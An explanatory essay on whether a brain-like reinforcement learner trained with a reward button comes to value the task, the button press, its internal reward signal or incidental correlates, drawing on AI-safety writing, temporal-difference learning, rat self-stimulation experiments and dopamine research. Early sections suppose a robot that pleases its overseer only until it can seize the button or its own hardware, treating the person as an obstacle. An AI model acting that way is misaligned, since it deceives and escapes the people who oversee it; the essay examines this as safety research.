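# Whether a brain-like learner rewarded by a button comes to value the button itself

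## What a reward button does inside a brain-like learner

Reinforcement learning trains a learner by rating the results of its actions with a number, called the reward signal, and changing the learner so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. Programmers usually write a formula that computes the reward, but a person can also give it. Suppose an office robot is controlled by software that learns in roughly the way a human brain does. Each time the robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin, a person presses a red button on the wall, which sends the software a reward of 1. After a few weeks the robot clears the floor reliably. The question is what the robot now wants.

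The scene is a slightly changed version of one the AI researcher Alex Turner used in 2022 to argue that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described how to make a brain-like learner want the button pressed, though he thinks nobody should rely on the method.

Watching the robot at work cannot show what it values, because four things always go together in training: rubbish lands in the bin, the person presses the button, the signal rises inside the robot, and the same blue walls surround it all. The robot could have come to value any of these, so each needs its own test.

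- The task: the robot wants rubbish to be in the bin. To test this, take the button off the wall, let the robot see that nobody will press anything again, and watch whether it goes on clearing up.
- The press: the robot wants the visible event of someone pushing the button, and it bins rubbish as a means to that. Cut the wire behind the button, show the robot the cut, and let it choose between a tidy office with no press and a press with the rubbish still on the floor. A robot that wants the press picks the press, although no reward will follow.
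- The reward signal: the robot wants the number inside its own software to be high. Give it a way to overwrite that number, with no rubbish and no press involved, and see whether it prefers this to both.
- An accidental correlate: the robot wants something that merely accompanied reward in training, such as blue walls. Let it choose between an empty blue room and a white room that contains rubbish, a bin, a person and a working button.

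Only the robot's first few choices after each change count, because it keeps learning and may soon want something else. For those choices to count, the robot also has to understand the change. It may also want one thing as a means to another. Byrnes's example, from the discussion under *Reward button alignment*, is someone who walks upstairs to get a sweater but has no interest in the stairs. The tests look for things the robot still pursues once they no longer lead to anything else.

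Astral Codex Ten's *Practically A Book Review* gives a similar list of three things a chess program trained by reward might be learning to pursue: control of its own internal reward signal, a trainer who wants to push the button, or boards with more white pieces than black.

A robot that wants a tidy office will keep it tidy even when no one is at the button. If it wants the button press or the reward signal instead, it has a reason to please the person only until it can take control of the button or its own hardware, after which the person becomes an obstacle.

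Wireheading means acting on one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what normally produces it. The term comes from the wires that experimenters put into rats' brains. Of the four candidates, only a desire for the reward signal is a desire to wirehead, as Byrnes insists in the same discussion. Eating when hungry produces reward in a person's brain, but wanting dinner is different from wanting reward, and he thinks the same is true of wanting the button pressed. A robot that grabs the button and holds it down all day has cheated the person, but it may still care only about the button.

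### The parts of the learner

The robot's learning software has four parts that matter here. One is the reward function, a fixed rule that turns events into the reward signal. In this robot, the rule sends 1 if the electrical contact behind the button closes and 0 otherwise. It doesn't refer to rubbish, so any judgement about tidiness comes from the person.

The world model is the robot's learned picture of how things work. It holds the concepts of bins, people and buttons, and it predicts the results of the robot's actions. The value function is a learned estimate of how good a situation or a plan is. The planner proposes plans, uses the world model to predict where each leads, and keeps the one the value function rates highest.

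The robot sees a can on the floor. The planner proposes putting it in the bin, and the world model predicts that the can will end up in the bin and a person will then press the button. The value function rates that prediction above the alternatives, so the robot carries out the plan. The person presses the button, the reward function sends 1, and the value function shifts to fit what happened.

*Reward button alignment* describes the same cycle in two steps. The learner picks a plan by generalizing from its current world model and value function, and after it has carried out the plan, the value function moves closer to the reward function. The reward function influences the choice of later plans only through these updates, so reading all of it can still leave open what the robot wants. Byrnes thinks the difficulty lies in the generalizing. A value function trained in an ordinary office has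 to give some rating to a plan such as "take the button home", and that rating is hard to predict.

### What "brain-like" claims

"Brain-like" refers to an algorithm. Byrnes claims that the human brain has much the same division of labour as the robot, and he describes the anatomy in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026. More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, begins life with useless output and becomes useful by learning. He calls this the learning subsystem, and it includes the world model, the value function and the planner. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is largely prewired. He calls it the steering subsystem, and one of its jobs is to send reward signals to the learning subsystem. On this account, the cortex learns in a similar way in squirrels and humans, and squirrels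 come to bury nuts because their brainstems reward it.

His best argument for the division is that genes cannot wire instincts to categories the brain learns during life. Mice instinctively run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a bird of prey. Genes could not attach that reaction to the visual cortex, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons there will come to represent birds. The instinct therefore needs a cruder visual system of its own, which in mammals is the superior colliculus in the brainstem. The same reasoning implies that innate reward circuits have no direct access to learned ideas such as debt or popularity. The office robot is an extreme case, since its reward function registers only a closed contact.

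The claim is disputed on more than one ground. Byrnes concedes that it resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which later, cleverer layers sit on top of a reptilian core. He calls that theory rubbish and rejects its evolutionary story, because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all the supposed layers, but he keeps the two-part division. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, is a sympathetic outsider, but in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* he still calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details". In its favour he cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its specific instructions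 there. This is decent evidence for an elaborate prewired teacher, but it gives little help with the question of the button, which depends on how the learning part attaches value to what it sees.

It is also unclear whether reward, as engineers define it, corresponds to anything in a person. In lecture slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever acts as reward in humans. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be something a person tries to achieve. The robot's reward signal meets the first demand by design. Asking whether the robot comes to value the button amounts to asking whether the signal ever meets the second.

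It is also unclear whether anyone will build such a learner. Marblestone reports that many AI researchers think large language models can do without continuous learning or a separate world model, and he accepts that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says the reason a language model produces a given output is 99% that a human would produce it in similar circumstances. A brain-like learner, in his view, would act because the action is part of a plan it wants to carry out, and it would want this because of its past and present rewards. The 99% is a figure of speech, but the contrast is still a reason not to apply conclusions about the robot to chatbots without further argument.

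### Planning and habit

A model-free learner acts on stored values or habits without forecasting anything, while a model-based learner uses its world model to plan. If a robot has been rewarded for putting cans in a bin and somebody moves the bin to the next room, a purely model-free robot carries the can to the old spot, gets no reward, and has to find the bin by trial and error. A model-based robot that saw the bin go through the door can follow it on the first attempt. Byrnes gives the everyday example of a restaurant. One delicious meal is enough to make a person go back, and the person then books a table and works out which bus to take around the roadworks, though nobody ever rewarded those steps.

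A model-free robot may store a high value for the sight of a button press, but it cannot devise a new way to cause one. A robot with a world model can work out that a finger or a broom handle is enough to press the button. Byrnes attributes part of his disagreement with Turner to this distinction. He thinks Turner mostly had in mind model-free methods, which adjust a network's tendencies to act, while he has in mind learners that plan with a value function.

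Habit also makes it harder to test whether the robot values the task. If it keeps binning rubbish after the button is gone, it may want a tidy office or may be repeating a stored routine. Hiding the bin helps distinguish these, since a robot that wants the rubbish in the bin has a reason to look for it.

### How value moves

The rule that changes the value function compares what happened with what the learner expected. In its usual form, temporal-difference learning, it has two lines:

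prediction error = reward received + value of what comes next − value expected

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Many versions of the rule also reduce the value of what comes next to account for delay, but the calculations here omit this. One reason to take the rule seriously as a model of the brain is that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel its error term, a finding that Asterisk describes as one of the foundations of the field.

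In this example, the press is the cue. Its value starts at 0, a reward of 1 follows each press, nothing follows the reward, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Reward | Value expected | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4th | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| 5th | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.969 |

Each reward closes half of the remaining gap between the reward the learner expects after a press and the reward it gets. As the press becomes a better predictor, the learner learns less from each reward, and a fully expected reward changes nothing.

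The same rule lowers the value when rewards stop. If someone now cuts the wire, the first unrewarded press gives an error of −0.969 and the value falls to 0.484, and the second press takes it to 0.242. Because the value falls so quickly, the tests above have to rely on early choices. Byrnes uses the same process to answer a commenter's worry that the robot might come to want something merely similar to the press, such as other red buttons being pressed. If the robot arranges for that, no reward comes, and within a few attempts the value of other red buttons collapses while the value of the real one does not.

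Other things happen around a button press, so a learner needs a way to determine which thoughts, sights or actions gain value when a reward arrives. This process is called credit assignment. Things that come shortly before the reward and reliably predict it gain the most value, and Byrnes expects a visible press to gain a lot because it comes immediately before every reward.

The task also gains value, but indirectly. When the can drops into the bin, no reward has arrived yet, so the error at that step depends on the value of the next step, the press. Both values start at 0. The value of the press climbs as in the table, while the value of the can in the bin goes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.688, 0.813, and both are heading for 1. By the end the two numbers are close, and a reader who inspected only them could not tell a robot that values tidiness from one that values the button. But the value of the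 can in the bin comes from the press, and under this rule it begins to fall if the press is removed.

Suppose that after the robot's five rewards, a lamp starts lighting at the same instant as the press. Under the standard simplification, the learner forms its expectation by adding the values of cues that appear together. The press contributes 0.969 and the lamp 0, so the error is only 0.031, and each cue gains half of that, 0.016. The two values now sum to 1, so no error remains and the lamp gains nothing from further practice. A new cue gains little value when an older cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. If the lamp and the press had appeared together from the first reward, each would have gained 0.5 at once. The lamp is equally informative in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot having learned about the press first.

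The blue walls end up with little value for a different reason. They are present not only when the person presses but also during all the hours when no one does. If the press and the walls both start with a value of 0, and a stretch of unrewarded time in the blue room follows each reward, then after three rounds the press has a value of 0.719 and the walls 0.141. The gap keeps widening because each unrewarded stretch lowers the walls' value. An accidental correlate of reward avoids this loss only if it is rarely or never present without the reward.

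Blocking stops a new cue from gaining value only if it arrives at the same moment as the older cue. Suppose the lamp lights in a separate step after the press, and the reward follows the lamp. When the lamp first comes on, the learner predicts the reward from the lamp's value alone, which is 0, so the error is the full 1. Over five rewards, the lamp's value rises through 0.5 and 0.75 to 0.969, just as the press's did. The first time this happens, the press is followed by the lamp, whose value is still 0, instead of a reward, so the press's value drops to 0.484. It recovers as the lamp gains value, reaching 0.843 after the fifth reward, but from now on it depends on the lamp's value.

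That calculation treats the press and the lamp as separate moments. If the learner still sees the press or has it in mind when the lamp lights, the press's value counts towards the expectation and partly blocks the lamp from gaining value. In the office, the reward signal comes after the press, so if the robot can perceive the signal as a separate event, blocking alone does not stop the signal from gaining value as the lamp did.

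## Animals and people that could stimulate their own brains, 1954 to 1986

The robot in the office has to bin some rubbish before a reward arrives. From the 1950s on, psychologists let rats set off something like the reward signal directly, with no task in between, and doctors later did the same for a few people. The first of these rats began in much the same position as the robot, because a person held the button.

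In late 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner were studying the reticular formation, a brainstem network that helps control waking, in Donald Hebb's psychology laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. One of Olds's electrodes missed this target and ended up in the basal forebrain, according to Peter Shizgal's review *Brain Stimulation Reward*. The rat could walk around a pen about five feet square, with light wires running from its head to the ceiling. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report written for NASA in the 1960s, the experimenter pressed a button each time the rat approached one corner, and more or less expected it to start avoiding the place. According to a National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Olds, he held the button in his hand and each burst of current lasted a quarter of a second.

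The rat kept going back to the corner. When the experimenters moved the rewarded spot, it searched wherever it had last received a burst of stimulation. They could lead it anywhere they liked by pressing the button at each step in the right direction. They later taught it to go to one arm of a T-shaped maze, and then to the other.

The rat came to value the corner where it received the current, rather than the button a person pressed to deliver it. It could perceive the corner, which went reliably with the current, but the movement of a thumb on the button meant nothing to it. Its attachment to the corner was also shallow, and it left as soon as the current came somewhere else.

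### The lever box

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats give themselves the current. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students, describes the experiment. Olds and Milner placed electrodes in various parts of the brains of 15 male rats and gave them three days to recover. Each rat then went into a box with a lever that sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to its electrode. The current was on for three hours a day and then off for 30 minutes, over two to four days. Olds and Milner measured the share of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

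| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The paper became famous for its four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the front of the brain. The two rats in the last row touched the lever only once it had stopped delivering current, so the current probably punished them. The percentages show how much of the session a rat spent at the lever, but not how fast it pressed. A rat that pressed once every 30 seconds would score 100% with only 120 presses an hour.

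Olds and Milner concluded that current in some places, above all the septal area, acts as a reward in its own right. The leading theory of the day held that an animal learns from a reward because it reduces a drive such as hunger, but these rats had no drive for the current to reduce. The paper's title uses the term "positive reinforcement", which means only that the rats repeated what produced the current. Olds introduced the word "pleasure" in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956), an article for *Scientific American*, and it has remained in use. Norgren's 2015 comment, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still describes the 1954 paper as having brought pleasure into the brain.

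### A day at the pedal

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) compared how often rats pressed a pedal with and without a reward. The pedal lay below the only opening in the box, so an unrewarded rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out, and five times an hour or fewer after that. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed 200 or more times an hour from the first hour. Rats with a punishing electrode pressed two or three times and then left the pedal alone. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more.

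The rate of pressing depended heavily on where the electrode was. The fastest rats, with electrodes in the tegmentum of the midbrain, reached 7,000 presses an hour. Rates around 5,000 were common in the posterior hypothalamus, and rates near the front of the forebrain were about 200. In one early survey of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

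Olds also gave some rats continuous access to the pedal for two days. One, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes behaved differently. One, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Olds called this genuine satiation and saw no sign of it in the hypothalamic rats.

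Popular retellings mix these animals up. A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes a rat with a septal electrode that stimulates itself without stopping, even to eat. But Olds found satiation in the septal area, and the 1954 rats ate normally outside their three-hour sessions. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, cites Olds's 1956 article for rats that pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In his 1958 article, the rat that pressed 5,000 times an hour had only one hour a day, and a different rat pressed through a day and a night at a little over 2,000 an hour.

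*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* is a better source for the idea that rats press until they collapse. It reports that rats with hypothalamic electrodes stopped only when physically exhausted. For the rat whose record Olds described in detail, exhaustion meant falling asleep after 26 hours and starting again when it woke.

### Pain and food as the price

A high rate of pressing shows that a rat likes to repeat something that takes little effort. Olds tested how much pain a rat would endure for brain stimulation, using a box with a lever at each end and a metal grid between them that shocked the rat's feet. The rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross the grid to get three more stimulations at the other. The experimenters raised the foot shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had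 not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, made hungry rats choose between food and brain stimulation. The rats could get food only by pressing a bar in the chamber where they could also work for stimulation, so any time they spent on stimulation was taken from their only meal. According to Shizgal, the rats worked for the stimulation instead of feeding and so starved themselves.

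That sentence needs qualifying. Routtenberg and Lindy tested septal as well as hypothalamic electrodes, and Olds's results give no reason to expect a rat with a septal electrode to press without limit. The rats also had food and current together only for a limited time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a rat would behave with both available all day. With each press, a rat chose between an immediate pulse of current and an immediate mouthful of food. Nothing suggests that it could foresee the combined effect of these choices, so it did not choose to starve.

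Olds compared the same rats hungry and full, and found that hunger increased pressing at some sites. One rat pressed three times as much when hungry, though only at one strength of current. At other sites the male hormone testosterone increased pressing, and sites that responded to either hunger or testosterone tended to respond in the opposite way to the other. He inferred that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and so on, packed closely together. If he was right, the electrode's effect was more specific than raising a single all-purpose reward signal, and a rat that skipped a meal for the current could have become keener to press the lever as it grew hungrier.

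Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows records of two rats that each had two levers. Both levers gave a burst of current, but one also made later bursts slightly stronger and the other made them slightly weaker. Over sessions of 360 and 240 minutes, the rats switched levers from time to time and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds. A rat that simply wanted the strongest current would have kept pressing the lever that raised it. This doesn't show that the rats wanted a moderate amount of reward, because a stronger current spreads to more nerve cells, and Olds had found places in the hypothalamus where the wider field began to reach punishing areas. Shizgal also cites a 1994 experiment by Simmons and Gallistel in which rats with long experience consistently chose stronger bursts over weaker ones.

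### Why the pressing stops, and what restarts it

When the experimenter cuts the current, the animals soon stop pressing the lever. In the 1954 experiment, rats with electrodes in the septal area had pressed it in at least three quarters of the 30-second periods when the current was available. In the half hour without current, they pressed it in 6% to 21% of the periods. Shizgal counts how quickly the pressing stops among the most striking features of the behaviour.

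Many rats also need what experimenters call priming. A rat that pressed thousands of times yesterday may ignore the lever today until the experimenter gives it a free pulse or two, and then it presses at full speed again. One explanation for both this and the rat's quick loss of interest when the current stops is that each pulse rewards the press that caused it and also leaves a brief urge for another. The urge fades when the current stops, and a free pulse brings it back.

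One of Olds's experiments limits this explanation. He trained rats to run a maze to a pedal that gave one burst and was then withdrawn, so they had to run the maze again for the next. All the rats were hungry; eight ran for current and seven for food. On the first run of each day, the rats running for current had received none since the day before. Those runs averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days. Olds pointed out that the rats ran straight to the goal with no "pretaste". So a rat can want the current without having just received it, and can remember where to get it. His grid experiment is weaker evidence on this point, because those rats had received three bursts just before each crossing, and the urge from those bursts may have given them some of their courage.

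The sudden stop doesn't show whether the rat valued the lever itself or only the current it delivered. A rat that valued the lever for its own sake would also stop pressing quickly, because the lever would lose value as the rewards failed to arrive, just as the robot's button did. The robot's first choices could distinguish these explanations because someone could show it the cut wire. Nobody can show a rat that the wire is dead, so it still expects the current when it first presses the lever after the cut, and by the time its pressing changes, it has already learned from the unrewarded presses.

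Other evidence suggests that levers matter to rats as a means to something else. Rats take another route when their usual path to a lever is blocked, and they have run uphill over hurdles to reach one. In the 1960s experimenters taught rats to press one lever up to 200 times to make a second lever come out, and only the second delivered current. The first rat in this research had no lever and went to a corner instead. In a master's thesis, *The Establishment of Durable Resistance to Extinction*, Hallonquist (1970) set out to keep rats responding by using signals previously paired with hypothalamic current. The project suggests that such signals did not keep their effect on their own.

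Still, if a rat will press one lever 200 times to get to a second, the second lever has gained value, even if that value comes only from what the lever leads to. How long the value lasts depends on how soon the animal learns that nothing follows a press. The rat experiments suggest that the value is lost quickly when an animal can test the lever thousands of times an hour.

Shizgal describes a theory from the 1990s in which the pulse acts as a false learning signal rather than as something the rat wants. If dopamine neurons signal the prediction error, the current might mimic that error, so the rat's brain would respond as if each press had turned out better than expected. It would raise the value of pressing each time, making the rat the victim of "a hallucination of value", in Shizgal's phrase. With an ordinary reward, the value of pressing levels off as the rat comes to expect the reward.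 If the electrode instead injects an error of 1 every time, whatever the rat expects, five presses at the robot's learning rate raise the value to 2.5, and it keeps climbing with further presses.

Such a rat would press because it valued pressing highly, without wanting the pulse itself. However, the value of pressing should then rise to the brain's upper limit for weak and strong currents alike, so a well-practised rat should have no preference between them, but Simmons and Gallistel's rats did. Shizgal suggests that the current mostly reaches the dopamine cells through other cells, so the rat's expectations could still cancel the signal. The pulse would then act like an ordinary reward, and it would remain unclear what the rat wants.

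### People with electrodes

People, unlike rats, can say why they pressed. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement* lists several teams that had put electrodes in patients' brains for treatment by 1963, and notes that the patients' reports were not extensive. Electrodes believed to be in the pathway that gave the highest rates of pressing in rats produced "extreme euphoria". Others relieved pain or brought a feeling of well-being. Several patients with frontal electrodes said they would like to marry the investigator. Patients were describing their feelings to the person who controlled the current, which may have influenced what they said.

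Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, let patients press a button to stimulate their own brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 paper, compares what two patients reported with how they pressed. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than getting a pleasurable response. Fast pressing in a rat therefore doesn't prove that the rat feels pleasure. Shizgal reaches the same conclusion by arguing that pleasure involves awareness, which uses scarce resources such as attention, and that a brain would work badly if every signal controlling action had to pass through awareness.

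Heath's later work is harder to use. In two 1972 papers he described stimulating the septal area of "patient B-19", a 24-year-old gay man, to produce heterosexual behaviour. *Scientific American*'s *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts the experiment. The experiment's aim would rule it out today, and a psychiatric patient who depends on an investigator for treatment cannot easily refuse him. The aim also weakens the evidence, because Heath wanted a particular change in his patient and judged for himself whether it had happened. He filmed his sessions, but the article's writer asked Tulane in 2005 for permission to see the films and did not get it. Some neuroscientists, including Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge, dispute whether patients in these early studies were reporting pleasure.

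The best-documented case of compulsive pressing is in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), which describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. According to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*, she had lived with chronic pain from an injury for more than a decade, had tried several drugs for it, and had a history of heavy drinking. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it compulsively.

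At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected washing and her family, according to the case report excerpt in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to adjust the current, and she often tampered with the device to increase its effect. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. In the last two years before the report, her compulsive use was accompanied by anxiety attacks, a sense of unreality, bouts of excessive water drinking and almost complete inactivity.

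Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. One case can show that such addiction is possible, but not how often it happens or to whom. The patient had a decade of pain and a drinking problem, which may have made her unusually likely to become dependent on anything that brought relief. Nobody can tell from the report how much she wanted the erotic feeling, how much she wanted relief from pain and how much she was unable to stop.

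Even so, she did two things that no rat in these experiments did. She worked on the device itself, because she understood that the current came from it and that she could make it stronger, and she asked to have it taken away. On most days the current outweighed her concern for her family, but she still cared about them, saw what it was doing to her, and wanted it to end. Of the robot's four possible desires, hers looks closest to a desire for the reward signal, but what she described was a feeling. A person may want a feeling without having any view about the neural signal that trains her brain, just as people wanted sugar before anyone knew about dopamine.

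### What a rat cannot show

A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain is wireheading in the literal sense, because its presses act directly on its reward circuits. But it cannot want to wirehead, because it cannot represent the electrode or what the electrode does. Its world model may contain the lever, the box, the way through the maze and whatever it senses when the pulse arrives, but it has no concept of a wire that carries current to its brain or of a signal that changes its later behavior.

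It is also uncertain how closely the current corresponds to the reward signal of a learning algorithm. Electricity excites many kinds of nerve cells around the tip of the electrode. Shizgal thinks the current in these experiments probably affects dopamine cells largely through the cells that feed into them. Only later methods, which use light to switch on chosen cells, could stimulate dopamine cells directly.

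The office robot might know much more than the rats did. If its world model includes its own hardware, it can learn that a wire runs from the button to a register in memory, and work out what would happen if the register always held a 1. That knowledge doesn't settle whether the robot would want this, and neither do the rat experiments, because the rats never faced the choice. Even a rat that had crossed a painful grid for the current had no reason to guard the cable above its head.

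## What dopamine experiments since the 1990s say about wanting a lever

Olds's electrodes excited every kind of nerve cell near their tips, so he could not tell which cells the rats were working to stimulate. By the 1990s, experimenters were recording single dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine across much of the front of the brain, and by about 2010 they could switch those cells on with pulses of light. Some of their experiments come close to the question about the office robot. When a lever always appears just before food, an animal learns that the lever predicts food, and it may also come to want the lever itself.

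### Firing that matches the prediction error

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, who recorded from monkeys, and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of dopamine neurons with the error term in temporal-difference learning. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55% and 80% of the neurons fired as the error term predicts. They fired faster when a reward came without warning or a cue predicted one. They did not react to a fully expected reward, and they fired more slowly when an expected reward failed to arrive. Each burst lasted one or two tenths of a second, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*.

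The robot's prediction errors follow the same pattern, and the rule also explains the burst at the cue. Suppose the press has reached a value of 0.969 and a person presses the button unannounced. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.969 − 0 = 0.969. This is almost as large as the error the first reward produced, and it raises the value of whatever came just before the press.

So the brain appears to have a signal that could make a lever valuable. But the burst at the cue might mean only that the lever predicts food, or it might mean that the monkey has come to want the lever for its own sake. Recordings alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out, they also cannot establish that the bursts cause any learning.

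### Wanting what one does not like

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence on whether dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical, as many researchers had long believed. In their own experiment, they used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating by themselves, but when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips much as healthy rats do. Berridge and Robinson concluded that the rats still liked sugar but had lost the urge to go and get it.

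Incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on an animal that meets it. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which involves some idea of what one will get and whether it is worth having. A smoker who has decided to quit may still feel the pull of a lit cigarette.

Wyvell and Berridge (2000) increased rats' "wanting" without increasing their liking by putting amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine. A cue for sugar then made the rats work harder, but they did not lick their lips more, a sign of liking, when they tasted sugar. Similarly, in experiments on people, drugs that reduce dopamine production do not consistently dull the high that volunteers report from addictive drugs.

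We can ask whether the robot wants a button pressed without first settling whether software can enjoy anything, because wanting and enjoying can occur separately even in rats.

If dopamine carries the prediction error, a burst changes what the animal will do next time, whereas if it carries incentive salience, a burst makes the thing in front of the animal attractive now. Both accounts predict that the burst will move from the food to the cue as the animal learns, so distinguishing them requires animals that fully understand what the cue predicts but are not attracted to it.

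### Rats that go to the lever and rats that go to the tray

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues found such animals in two lines of rats they had bred for twenty generations, one to explore new places eagerly and the other to show little interest in them. In each trial, a lighted lever slid out of the wall for 8 seconds, and as it went back in, a banana-flavoured pellet fell into a tray beside it, whatever the rat did. Each of the 12 sessions had 25 trials, on average a minute and a half apart.

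Both lines learned equally fast that the lever signalled food. The ten exploring rats began to rush to the lever and grapple with it, going to the tray only afterwards. The other ten went to the empty tray as soon as the lever appeared and waited there. Researchers call the first behaviour sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking.

| | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|
| When the lever comes out | Run to the lever | Run to the tray |
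| Dopamine burst at the lever, over six sessions | Grows | No reliable growth |
| Dopamine burst at the food | Shrinks | Stays |
| After seven sessions on a dopamine blocker, tested without it | Have not learned to approach the lever | Approach the tray as if they had never had the drug |

The dopamine measurements came from the nucleus accumbens of five rats in each line. Only the sign-trackers' dopamine response shifted from the food to the cue, as the monkeys' had. For the drug test, 22 sign-trackers and 16 goal-trackers received flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The drug suppressed both behaviours while it was active. On the drug-free eighth day, the goal-trackers behaved as though they had learned while on the drug, but the sign-trackers did not. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is necessary for a cue to become attractive but not for an animal to learn what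 the cue predicts.

Another of their tests is the most direct in this literature of whether a rat wants the lever. The day after training ended, each rat could poke its nose into a hole to make the lever come out for two seconds, but no food followed. Over 40 minutes, both sign-trackers and goal-trackers used this hole more than a second hole that did nothing, and the sign-trackers used it more than the goal-trackers did.

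Hope of food may be enough to explain why the goal-trackers poked the hole, since the lever had always brought food. It doesn't explain the sign-trackers' extra effort, because both groups had learned the same thing about the lever. The sign-trackers seem to have valued the lever beyond its use as a predictor of food. The evidence is modest. The test involved 37 rats, including controls that had seen lever and food at unrelated times, and the difference between the lines narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.04). Flagel and colleagues note that earlier work with ordinary rats found the same difference. They also found the same split in dopamine when they recorded from 11 ordinary rats, so it isn't limited to the specially bred lines.

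If a lever has value of its own to a rat, the rat should keep going to it after the food loses its value, just as a robot that values pressing a button should still press it after someone cuts the wire. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that after experimenters made the food unattractive, rats stopped going to the tray but kept going to the lever. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* lists two other teams with similar findings and one, Derman and colleagues, that disputes them.

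### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons show a stronger pull to a cue. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, just before giving hungry pigeons grain. The pigeons did not have to peck the key to get the grain, but 68 of 70 did so within 160 trials, and most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

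Williams and Williams (1969) then arranged for a peck to put out the light and cancel the grain for that trial, so a bird that never pecked would have eaten every time. As Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) recount in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, most of the birds kept pecking, less often than before but enough to lose a good deal of food, and only one collected more than 90% of the grain. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether the birds were pecking to put the light out. He left the key lit after a peck but still cancelled the grain, and his pigeons pecked on 50% to 66% of trials.

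The robot's learning rule shows how the key's pull on the pigeon persists. Suppose the key has a value of 0.667 and the learning rate is again 0.5. The pigeon pecks, no grain comes, and the value halves to 0.333. The key is now less tempting, so the pigeon holds back on the next trial. Grain follows the light, and the value climbs back to 0.667. This cycle keeps restoring the key's value, whereas the value of the robot's button falls toward zero after someone cuts the wire behind it, because no press is ever rewarded again.

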